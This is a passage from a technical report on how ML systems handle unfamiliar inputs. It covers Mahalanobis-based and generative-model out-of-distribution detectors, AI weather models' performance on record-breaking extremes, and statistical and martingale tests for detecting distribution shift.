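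The difference came from how well the features fitted the Gaussian assumption. The Swin model has 1,024 features per image. If they were normal, the length of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squares) would hardly vary within a class, for the same reason that D hardly varies in the table. When Müller and Hein drew artificial features from the fitted Gaussians, the lengths stayed close to the class average. The real lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails. The classes also didn't share one covariance. In a random direction, the variance of a Swin class typically differed from the shared value by about 51%, compared with 22% for the vision transformer. The vision transformer's feature lengths were also roughly what a Gaussian fit predicts.

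For the Swin model, images with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not. To test this, Müller and Hein multiplied the features of the unfamiliar images by a constant and left the familiar ones alone. The detector caught every unfamiliar image when the features were doubled. It missed all of them when the features were halved, and it classified even a vector of zeros as familiar.

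The table helps explain that last result. The training images' squared distances from their own class means average exactly the number of features, here 1,024, because the covariance matrix is computed from those same deviations. Small deviations in every direction therefore add up to put a familiar image far from its class mean. A vector of zeros lacks this random variation, so it can be closer to a class mean than most real members of the class.

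Black or single-color images are a practical case because they cause little activity in a network and often produce a short feature vector. The Swin detector missed at least 10% of the images in 10 of 17 sets of synthetic images that should be easy to detect. A vision transformer first trained to match images with text missed at least 10% in 14 of the sets.

Setting the cut-off from data holds the false-alarm rate at 5%, but it doesn't prevent the misses, which occur because the score ranks unfamiliar images below familiar ones.

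*Mahalanobis++* addresses this by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and distances, so that only the vector's direction counts. This brought the features closer to a normal distribution and made the class variances more similar. The table shows average miss rates over 44 ImageNet classifiers, with the confidence and energy scores from the previous section for comparison.

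| Score | Missed, average of five datasets | Missed, NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 52.7% | 58.9% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 58.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 42.9% |

The new score cut the Swin model's miss rate on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%, and it failed on none of the 17 synthetic sets for the three models whose results appear in the paper's main text. But the average classifier still missed more than 40% of the NINCO photographs, and the best of the 44 missed 18.4%.

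Rescaling reduced the five-dataset miss rate for 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with a recipe called "augreg", including the one in the comparison above, whose miss rate on NINCO rose from 31.3% to 35.7%. Their feature lengths already needed little correction. Rescaling can also discard useful information, because unfamiliar natural images often had longer feature vectors than familiar ones. Another version of the model in the comparison, with the same initial training but a different final stage, was slightly more accurate. Yet with this version, the original distance missed 69.8% of the NINCO photographs, and the rescaled distance missed 45.9%.

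An engineer can look for this kind of trouble without any unfamiliar data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight geometric measurements of a classifier's training features and weights, such as how tightly each class clusters, to predict a shortlist of detectors that would suit it. They fitted the predictor on one network architecture and applied it to another. The best detector on the shortlist came closer to the best available detector than any single fixed choice did, cutting the average shortfall by 55% to 80%. This comparison somewhat favors the shortlist, because an engineer would still have to pick the right detector from it.

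### Why a generative model can prefer unfamiliar images

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data so that it can produce new examples. Many such models can also compute the probability density of an input, called its likelihood. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed using a density model to reject network inputs with a low likelihood.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that a model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to the kind it was trained on. The paper tested Glow, which turns images into normally distributed noise through reversible steps, after training it on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and images of house numbers averaged 2.39, where a lower number means a more probable image. Over 3,072 dimensions, that gap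 makes the density of a typical house-number image higher by a factor of nearly 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing also assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing.

Two other types of generative model had the same problem, and stopping the training early didn't prevent it. The problem didn't occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers. The CIFAR-10 model gave house numbers a high likelihood but never generated an image that looked like one.

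High density and rare occurrence are compatible for the reason given above: the densest region of a high-dimensional distribution can contain almost none of its probability. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a formula from 2022 that shows when the ranking reverses. Let P be the distribution of familiar images, Q that of unfamiliar ones, and M the model. The average log-likelihood of familiar images minus that of unfamiliar ones is

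KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL measures how badly the model fits a distribution and is never negative. H is entropy, which is higher for more varied data. Even a perfect model, for which KL(P‖M) is zero, ranks the unfamiliar images higher if their entropy is low enough.

Suppose each familiar feature follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each unfamiliar feature follows one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5. For each feature, KL(Q‖M) is 0.32 and the entropy difference is −0.69, so the total is about −0.37. With 3,072 features, the typical unfamiliar input has a density about 10⁵⁰⁰ times that of the typical familiar one. Images of house numbers resemble the narrower curve because they are smoother and less varied than photographs of animals and vehicles.

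Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding random noise to the house-number images. The noise raised the images' entropy without making their content any more different from that of CIFAR-10. With enough noise, a Glow model's likelihood separated the two datasets almost perfectly.

A real monitor can't add noise only to unfamiliar inputs, because inputs don't come labeled as familiar or unfamiliar. Kim and Yoon therefore compare each input with stored features of the training images, and add more noise the less it resembles the closest one. Likelihood then ranks familiar images higher on all ten pairs of datasets they tried. But the method works about as well when the generative model receives only the noise. So the comparison with stored features supplies the information about novelty, and the likelihood mostly measures how much noise the method added.

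### The typicality test

If familiar inputs have a characteristic likelihood, a monitor can flag inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training images.
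2. Compute the same average over a batch of new images, and take the size of the difference from the training average.
3. Repeat the second step on many random batches of held-out familiar images, and set the cut-off at the difference that 1% of them exceed.
4. Flag a new batch if its difference exceeds the cut-off.

For a normal distribution, the test amounts to checking whether an input's squared distance from the mean is close to d, the number of dimensions, so it would flag the mean itself.

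With the CIFAR-10 model, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches and all ten-image batches of house numbers, but only about 1% of batches of familiar images. The test needs batches because the likelihoods of single familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. But a deployed system may receive one unfamiliar image among many familiar ones, and averaging would hide it. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applied the test to single images and reported detecting house numbers and single-color images better than earlier models did.

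Larger batches don't help when unfamiliar images have typical likelihoods, because a single number for each image can't separate two groups if its distribution is the same in both. The CIFAR-10 model flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects. For a model trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR images were so alike that Nalisnick and colleagues judged reliable detection impossible.

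### Likelihoods from diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, produce much better images than the models of 2018, but their likelihoods are still poor detectors of unfamiliar inputs. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compared scores on 12 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The table gives each score's AUROC, where guessing would give 50%.

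| Score | Average, 12 pairs | CIFAR-10 vs. house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs. CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 58.4% | 54.5% | 48.0% |
| Typicality test | 70.1% | 71.4% | 53.8% |
| Reconstruction error | 81.7% | 94.4% | 46.2% |
| DUO | 89.7% | 98.6% | 65.7% |

Diffusion likelihood did little better than guessing on the original problem pair. It still outperformed Glow, whose AUROC on that pair was below 10% according to Kim and Yoon.

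Reconstruction error does better on average. The detector adds noise to an image, lets the diffusion model remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. But this score can also reverse, giving familiar inputs the larger error. Suppose every familiar value is either −1 or 1, and the noise is too strong to show which. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is 0, so a familiar value has an error of 1, while an unfamiliar value of 0 has none. Javid and colleagues prove a many-dimensional version of this, and combine reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly the model's internal features respond to small changes in the input. The combination, DUO, takes 0.28 seconds per image on a data-center GPU and requires a diffusion model trained on the familiar data. It is close to perfect on several pairs but weak on similar photographs.

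Computing likelihoods from a classifier's features instead of pixels helps on some datasets. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained diffusion models on the features of standard image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, the likelihood had an AUROC of 87.3% on unfamiliar images that resembled the training data and 91.7% on less similar ones, a few points below the best established detectors. For a 200-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 52.2% and 63.8%. A plain Gaussian that ignored correlations reached 70.9% and 77.2% on the same ImageNet tests. It took under a minute to fit on a laptop processor, while the diffusion model took about 19 hours on a GPU. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly tuned for 200 classes.

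Even with a better model, density would still depend on the scale used to record a variable. If x has the exponential density e^(−x), the density is 0.90 at x = 0.1 and 0.37 at x = 1, so 1 looks more unusual. If an engineer records ln(x) instead, the densities at the same two points become 0.09 and 0.37, so 0.1 looks more unusual, although the data and the model's accuracy haven't changed. Järve and colleagues prove that ranking by density gives the best possible AUROC if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the chosen coordinates, but an engineer rarely has grounds for assuming that about inputs nobody has seen.

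Likelihood can still be informative when it takes the model's answer into account. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 without trucks and gave its predicted labels to a diffusion model. When the classifier confidently mislabeled a truck, the estimated likelihood was much lower than for confident correct answers. This is the link between unfamiliarity and error that the third premise depends on, although the evidence comes from a single left-out class.

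### Nearest-neighbor scores

A nearest-neighbor detector stores the features of the training inputs and scores a new input by its distance to the closest one, or to the k-th closest so that a single odd training example has less influence. It doesn't assume that the features follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. If the training features are spread evenly around a circle of radius 10, a Gaussian fitted to them has its mean at the empty center, where the Mahalanobis distance is zero but the nearest-neighbor distance is 10.

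This advantage can disappear in high dimensions. Suppose a detector stores a million points from a standard normal distribution with 1,024 features. A new point from the same distribution is typically about 41 from its nearest neighbor, because two random points differ a little in every direction. The distribution's mean is only about 29 from its nearest neighbor, so the detector scores it as more familiar than a typical new point. The problem is milder with real features, which vary in far fewer independent directions. Nearest-neighbor detectors also often rescale features to unit length, which keeps inputs away from the center.

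The main drawback of nearest-neighbor detection is the storage and computation it needs. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so storing 1,024 features for each takes about 5 gigabytes at standard precision, while the class means and covariance matrix of a Mahalanobis detector take about 8 megabytes. An exact search compares each new input with every stored vector, which takes several hundred times as much arithmetic as the Mahalanobis score. Approximate search and storing only a sample of the training data both reduce the computation, but they can miss the true nearest neighbor.

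Nearest-neighbor distance is among the best methods on small datasets. In the comparison by Järve and colleagues, it had the highest AUROC, 90.6%, for separating CIFAR-10 images from similar unfamiliar ones, but it still missed 34% of the unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Across the 44 ImageNet classifiers that Müller and Hein tested, it missed an average of 48.9% of unfamiliar images and 61.5% of the NINCO photographs, while Mahalanobis++ missed 34.9% and 42.9%. Both methods used features of unit length, so a likely reason for the gap is the covariance matrix, which the Mahalanobis detector uses to account for the directions in which familiar images normally vary. Nearest-neighbor distance weights all directions equally. A Gaussian fit can therefore be useful for ranking inputs even where its tail probabilities are wrong.

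## Extreme inputs beyond the training range: record-breaking weather

The detectors in the last two sections look for inputs from a different distribution than the training data. An input can also come from the same distribution and still be more extreme than any training example. The fourth premise then holds, because the source of inputs hasn't changed, but the model hasn't been trained on comparable examples.

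Record-breaking weather is bound to occur. If the annual maximum temperatures at a location are exchangeable across years, next year has a 1 in 40 chance of exceeding all of the past 39. The chance of at least one new record in the next m years is m/(39 + m), which reaches 50% after 39 years and keeps rising. A global forecasting system covers so many places that it encounters records every year.

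The shape of the tail affects how far new records exceed old ones, but not how often records are broken. If the record stands at 3σ, a new record exceeds it by an average of 0.28σ for a normal variable and 1.6σ for a Student-t variable with ν = 3.

### Why a good fit doesn't constrain what lies beyond the data

Engelke and colleagues explain that flexible models such as neural networks make almost no assumptions about how the data arose. This helps them interpolate where data is dense, but leaves their behavior arbitrary where there is no data.

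Suppose the true relation is y = x², and the training data run from x = 0 to x = 10. A random forest, which averages the outputs of similar training examples, can't predict more than the largest output in its training data, so at x = 20 it predicts about 100. A ReLU network that continues in a straight line from x = 10 predicts about 300. The true value is 400, so both predictions are too low, even though both models may fit the training data almost perfectly. If the true curve had leveled off at x = 10, the training data would have been the same, but the forest would have been right.

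### Training without the strongest cyclones

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested extrapolation by removing extremes from the training data of FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts global weather six hours ahead and repeats the step to forecast further ahead. The model learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European forecasting center ECMWF.

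Lower central pressure means a stronger cyclone. Sun and colleagues removed every training sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which excluded roughly the Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made a second training set by removing a quarter of the samples at random while keeping the strong storms. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 storms whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

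Networks trained with strong storms predicted the intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all of their forecasts fell below 970 hPa. Networks trained without strong storms kept Lee above 980 hPa for all five days. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the reduced training set, these networks weakened it.

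The usual accuracy checks did not reveal the problem, because the networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, storm tracks and Category 1 and 2 storms. A monitor would also have had trouble, because half of the tests started a day before the storm crossed 988 hPa, when its pressure was still within the training range, and the networks forecast an unremarkable storm. An extreme outcome can therefore follow from an input that isn't extreme, which is a problem for the third premise.

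Removing strong storms from only one ocean harmed the forecasts less. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms still forecast intensification there, and matched the networks trained on all the data on 3 of 13 storms. Cyclones outside the tropics with equally low pressure stayed in every training set but didn't help, probably because they form by a different mechanism. The experiment covers one kind of event and one fairly old model, since training 25 copies of a newer model would have taken far more computation.

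### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, where the highest value in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. Learning from other regions may also explain these successful forecasts.

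Storms of the same type had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. To test whether GraphCast relied on those storms, the researchers capped the storms' rainfall at 30 mm in the training data, left Dubai's own data unchanged, and trained the model further. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, while its wind and pressure forecasts remained good. The researchers call learning from similar storms elsewhere "translocation", as opposed to extrapolation from weaker local storms.

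The result is good evidence that GraphCast transfers what it learns between regions, but weaker evidence that it can't extrapolate, because capping trained the model to associate strong storms with little rain, whereas the cyclone experiment only removed examples. Missing examples can't fully explain why GraphCast forecast just 30 to 60 mm for five storms that brought 90 mm or more, since its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. The researchers attribute part of the error to smoothing, because neural networks learn fine detail less well than broad patterns.

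The Dubai storm would also have been hard to catch with a separate threshold on each input. Wind and humidity were both within their local training ranges, and only their combination, the northward transport of moisture, was unprecedented.

### Record heat, cold and wind

AI weather models have had mixed results on individual extreme events. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) examined FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast in case studies. The AI models did well on the 2021 North American winter storm, but they did worse than ECMWF's physics-based model on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

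Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every 2020 reading that broke the 1979–2017 record for its location and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. Heat records were about five times as common as cold ones, which suggests that many came from a warming climate, not just rare draws from an unchanged distribution.

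Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all readings, the AI models were more accurate on wind, and all but Pangu-Weather were more accurate on temperature at most lead times. On record-breaking readings, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and made them too mild, and their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a reading broke the record. The researchers call this an "implicit (soft) cap". The pattern was the same in 2018.

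Both results can hold because only about 1 in 1,100 temperature readings was a heat record. Suppose a physics model has the same average squared error on records as on other readings. If an AI model's average squared error were 10% lower than the physics model's on ordinary readings and ten times higher on records, its overall average would still be about 9% lower.

### Mean forecasts and ensembles

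The three AI models each give a single forecast. Such models are often trained to minimize squared error, which on average is lowest when the forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose that tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the record is 40°C. The best forecast by this measure is 39°C, so the model doesn't forecast a record even though the chance of one is 50%. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which might reach 42°C. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* that comparing the two kinds of forecast is therefore unfair.

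Averaging can explain why AI models forecast too few records, but not why their errors were larger than those of HRES on the records that occurred. If half the simulations forecast 42°C and half forecast 36°C, then on days that reach 42°C the mean forecast is off by 3 degrees. A simulation drawn at random is off by 6 degrees half the time, which gives a larger root-mean-square error of 4.2 degrees. HRES must have had some other advantage. On the records of 2022, its forecasts were hotter than the average of ECMWF's ensemble more than 80% of the time, whereas a typical member's would be hotter about half the time. Its finer resolution may be one reason.

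An ensemble is a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. Comparing ensembles avoids the problem of comparing a mean with a single simulation. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also tested a standard correction that replaces the physics ensemble with a normal distribution and adjusts its mean and variance based on past errors.

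| Forecast | Records hotter than every member | Records observed ÷ records forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The AI ensembles missed far fewer records than the raw physics ensemble, and their probabilities were nearly right. The corrected ensemble also missed few records, but it forecast about 40% more records than occurred. Wessel and colleagues suggest that the normal curve it used had too heavy a tail for record temperatures. A normal curve can therefore also overstate extremes when the true tail is lighter.

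This is strong evidence against a general rule that AI models fail on records, but the test didn't isolate extrapolation. The records are relative to 1979–2017, and both AI models were trained on later data too, so some of the records may have been within their training range. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) also describes using 2022 to guide the design of FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, so that year was not a fully independent test.

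The results also depend on the reference data. ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818 heat readings above the old records, and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI ensembles did worse than the physics ensemble on some measures when scored against ERA5, but did better again when scored against 5,778 weather stations. Even then, 50–52% of records were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

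### Good hurricane tracks, weak peak winds

Zhang and colleagues note that AI models appear to predict the paths of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models do, but tend to underestimate the intensity of the most extreme storms.

Forecasting a cyclone's track well doesn't require much extrapolation because, according to Sun and colleagues, the path depends largely on large-scale winds, which aren't rare even when the storm is. A cyclone's strength is harder to forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared FGN with the physics ensemble on 41 storms from 2025. FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position for about 90% of them, but it underestimated peak winds, which the physics ensemble forecast more accurately.

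Training data may explain much of that weakness. Cyclones are too weak in ERA5 itself, and even after FGN was trained further on better data, its storms were close to ERA5's in strength. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) presents a DeepMind model that also learned from a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were on average as accurate as those leading operational models made at least a day later.

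The same model can produce an ensemble of up to 1,000 forecasts at a time. If the model correctly assigns an outcome a 1 in 200 chance, that outcome appears at least once in 22% of 50-forecast ensembles and 99% of 1,000-forecast ones. A larger ensemble still can't include an outcome to which the model assigns zero probability.

Researchers can also try to generate extremes that are missing from the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of a simulation of Hurricane Fiona until the storm turned towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The simulated storm's minimum pressure was over 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as training data, although the weather model limits how realistic the storms can be.

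### Why Gaussian noise can produce tails that are too light

Many generative models turn random noise into realistic examples, and the noise limits the tail of their output. Engelke and colleagues cite proofs for generative adversarial networks, which are one example. Their output has an upper limit if the noise is uniform and is light-tailed if the noise is Gaussian.

A ReLU generator's output grows at most in proportion to its input noise, so a very large output requires very large noise, which is extremely improbable under a normal distribution.

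Suppose a generator must turn one standard normal value z into a Student-t variable with ν = 3. At z = 3.09, which normal noise exceeds once in 1,000 draws, the output should be 5.9 standard deviations. At z = 4.75, the one-in-a-million level, it should be 59.6. A network that fits perfectly up to z = 3.09 and then continues in a straight line reaches only 17.2. A true Student-t variable exceeds 17.2 about once in 24,000 draws, so the generator produces values that large roughly 40 times too rarely.

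One fix is to give the generator heavy-tailed noise, since a linear function preserves the shape parameter of a power-law tail. Another is to fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the tail of each variable, convert all variables to a common scale, and train the generator to learn only how they vary together. Neither guarantees that the model gets joint extremes right, such as high wind and heavy rain in the same storm. Engelke and colleagues cite a result that the extremes from standard ReLU generators concentrate in a finite number of directions.

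The proofs don't directly cover FGN. It uses 32 Gaussian noise values per forecast step, but it feeds each step into the next, which can amplify the noise. Pooling light-tailed forecasts from different starting conditions can also produce a heavy tail, just as pooling normal readings with different spreads can. The corrected ensemble's excess of forecast records also suggests that a light tail is not a defect for temperature.

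### Which findings apply to other models

The argument that records must occur applies outside meteorology, as does the example of two models that fit the same data and then diverge. Engelke and colleagues cite similar extrapolation problems in predicting protein fitness and peak river flows. Training on squared error should also make predictions of extremes too mild in any model that predicts a single number, such as electricity demand.

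Translocation depends much more on the subject. The same physics governs storms over Dubai and Florida, and weather training data cover the whole globe, but a model of one factory's machines may have no comparable failures elsewhere to learn from. Weather forecasters can also check their models against outcomes within days and compare them with physics simulations, which Zhang and colleagues recommend running alongside AI. Few other fields have an independent model as good as these simulations.

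Without such a model, an engineer has to assume how the pattern continues. Engelke and colleagues describe one such assumption for classifiers with heavy-tailed inputs. Under certain conditions, the best prediction for a very large input depends only on the proportions between its features, not on its overall size, so the engineer can train on the largest available inputs and apply the result to larger ones. One condition is that each class keeps a stable share of the inputs as they become more extreme, so the method isn't justified if only one class produces the very largest inputs.

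## Detecting that inputs have changed, and what such an alarm adds to a monitor

The fourth premise is that familiar inputs keep the distribution they had when the engineer set the threshold, even if unfamiliar inputs occasionally appear. Users, sensors and habits change, so nobody can establish this in advance. The practical question is how soon an engineer can detect that the premise no longer holds.

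### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

A distribution shift can change how often each input occurs, how often each correct answer occurs, or which answer is correct for a given input.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Visible without correct answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The correct answer to each input | Yes |
| Label shift | How often each answer is correct | What inputs with a given answer look like | Usually |
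| Concept drift | The correct answer to a given input | Often the inputs | Not if the inputs stay the same |

Typos in an exam question cause covariate shift because they change the input but not the correct answer. Suresh and colleagues put typos in 5% of the words in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano.

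*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) defines label shift as a change in the distribution of labels that does not change the distribution of inputs for each label. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of X-rays that show pneumonia and 10% of those that don't. During an outbreak, 30% of patients have pneumonia and 79% of the flags are right. When the outbreak ends and only 5% of patients have pneumonia, 32% of the flags are right, although pneumonia looks the same as before.

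Concept drift is the hardest change to notice. In a recession, applicants with the same income and debts as last year's may default twice as often. A lender's model receives the same kinds of applications and gives the same answers. The inputs don't show that those answers are now wrong, so the lender finds out only from the defaults, perhaps a year later.

### Judging one input and judging a stream

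An OOD detector checks one input at a time, while a stream monitor compares a batch of recent inputs with the reference data and can find changes that no single input reveals. For example, if a clinic's patients go from half children to nine-tenths children, each patient is still of a familiar kind, and only the proportions are new.

Asadi tested this with the seven data sets described earlier by drawing windows of normal records in which the most common clusters were over-represented. On the three data sets where nearly every record stayed close to a known cluster, counting the records outside every cluster was no better than guessing at detecting the change. Tests that compared the whole window with the reference data usually detected it.

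A stream alarm detects that something about a batch has changed, but not which inputs to distrust. It can therefore prompt an investigation or retraining, but it can't stop a particular bad decision.

### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test measures whether two batches differ by more than chance would explain. A common version has four steps.

1. Take a reference sample and a window of recent inputs.
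2. Compute a number that measures how different they are.
3. Pool the two samples, shuffle them, split them again into groups of the original sizes, and recompute the number. Repeat this 999 times.
4. Raise an alarm if the original number is among the 10 highest of the 1,000.

If nothing has changed and the inputs are exchangeable, the original split is just another random split, so the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. This bound holds for any distribution and any measure of difference.

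The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is a simple measure for a single score. If 60% of reference scores lie below 10 but only 45% of recent ones do, the gap at 10 is 15 percentage points, and the statistic is the largest such gap at any value. For inputs with many features, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity k that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance:

MMD² = average k within the reference + average k within the window − 2 × average k between them

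If both samples come from the same distribution, inputs are on average as similar across the samples as within them, so the result is close to zero. A third approach is to train a classifier to distinguish reference inputs from recent ones. If the classifier does better than chance on inputs it wasn't trained on, the samples differ.

The 1% false-alarm guarantee covers a single test. An engineer who runs the test every day should expect three or four false alarms a year and has a 97% chance of at least one.

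### Tests that can run forever

Sequential tests avoid this problem by treating the monitor as a gambler. The gambler starts with $1 and, before each input arrives, bets on where that input's score will rank among the reference scores. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1. Such a process, whose expected next value equals its current value, is called a martingale.

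The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is $100 for α = 1%. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays fair games has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, because otherwise the average outcome would exceed $1. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) uses a standard form of this result, Doob's inequality, to limit false warnings. This guarantee is much stronger than a daily test's, because it limits the chance of raising any false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

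Suppose the gambler always stakes 40% of current wealth on the next score being above the reference median. Wealth is multiplied by 1.4 after a correct bet and by 0.6 after a wrong one. If a shift puts 70% of scores above the old median, wealth grows by about 8.6% per input and typically reaches $100 after 56 inputs. If the shift is a quarter as large, with only 55% of scores above the old median, the best stake is 10% and reaching $100 takes about 920 inputs, so detection takes about 16 times as long.

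Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, prove that the same relation holds more generally, with detection time growing roughly as one over the square of the signal. They keep the reference sample fixed. Many older monitors add each new input to it, so after a shift the changed inputs enter the reference sample and make later changed inputs look normal.

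A fixed sample needs care too, since its own quirks affect every comparison. With 99 reference scores, the first new score has a 1 in 100 chance of beating them all. If it does, the reference scores were probably a little low by chance, and the next score has a 2 in 101 chance of beating them all. In general, with n reference scores, the chance that new score number t takes rank j is

(1 + earlier new scores that took rank j) / (n + t)

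Kuang and Xia use these probabilities to set the odds, which keeps every bet fair.

The choice of bet decides which shifts the monitor can detect. A bet on high ranks gains nothing if scores spread out equally in both directions, so Kuang and Xia run a second gambler who bets on extreme ranks at either end, and average the two fortunes. They also prove that the size of the reference sample limits the power of every test that makes no assumption about the distribution. In their method, with n reference scores, the average signal from a lasting shift shrinks to (n + 1)/(n + t) of its original size by the t-th new score, because a small persistent difference becomes hard to tell from chance variation in the reference sample. With 99 reference scores, a tenth of the signal is left by the 901st new score. Running the monitor for longer therefore can't make up for too little reference data.

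A shift that starts late also takes longer to detect, because the gambler who stakes 40% tends to lose money while nothing changes. After 100 unchanged inputs, the gambler typically has about 1/6,000 of a dollar. If the 70% shift starts then, reaching $100 takes about 160 inputs instead of 56. One remedy is to divide the dollar among many gamblers who start at different times. If the one who starts at input t gets 1/(t(t + 1)) of a dollar, the shares add up to $1. If the shift starts at input 1,000, the gambler who starts then needs about 220 inputs to reach $100. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) use a refined version of this idea in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*. Their method's detection delays depended much less on when the shift began than those of earlier methods.

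With enough data, all of these tests will also detect harmless changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) therefore applies a sequential test to the model's loss, so that an alarm means the model has become worse by a chosen measure. This test can also detect concept drift, but it requires correct answers for at least some of the new inputs, and those answers may arrive late or never.

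### Why a few new inputs barely move an average

Suppose that 0.1% of inputs start coming from a new source and score five standard deviations higher than the rest. The mean score rises by 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 standard deviations. The standard error of a mean of n scores is 1/√n standard deviations, so the rise equals three standard errors when

3/√n = 0.005, which gives n = 360,000

By then, 360 new inputs have arrived, but the chance of an alarm is still only about 50%, because the average lies at the cut-off and random variation can push it to either side. Reaching a 90% chance takes about 730,000 inputs. A service with a million requests a day would receive that many within a day, but a hospital that takes 200 scans a day would need ten years.

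Other summaries of the whole distribution have the same problem. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap can't exceed 0.1 percentage points here, and detecting a gap that small takes about 1.9 million inputs, even with a 5% false-alarm rate and a perfectly known reference distribution.

Counting extreme scores works much better than tracking the mean. A cut-off at three sigmas flags 97.7% of the new inputs and, if familiar scores are normal, only 0.135% of the familiar ones. The extra alarms then exceed three standard errors of the usual count after about 13,000 inputs, 28 times sooner than the change in the mean reaches three standard errors. If familiar scores instead follow the Student-t curve with ν = 3, false alarms are more common and detection takes about 66,000 inputs.

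Asadi's experiments show the same contrast. The table gives each method's AUROC for distinguishing changed windows of up to 500 records from unchanged ones. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | 2% of records new | 10% of records new | Familiar records, new proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting records outside every known cluster | 86% | 97% | 22% |
| MMD | 60% | 99% | 99% |
| Classifier | 60% | 94% | 92% |
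| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on main directions of variation | 57% | 97% | 96% |

The first two columns are averages over seven data sets, and the last is an average over the three in which nearly all records stayed close to known clusters. When only 2% of the records were new, the tests that compare whole samples did about as well as guessing. Counting did well at 2%, but when the proportions changed, it rated windows as *more* normal, probably because records from the largest clusters are seldom outliers. An engineer who expects both new records and changed proportions therefore needs to use counting alongside a whole-sample test.

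### Why no detector works against every shift

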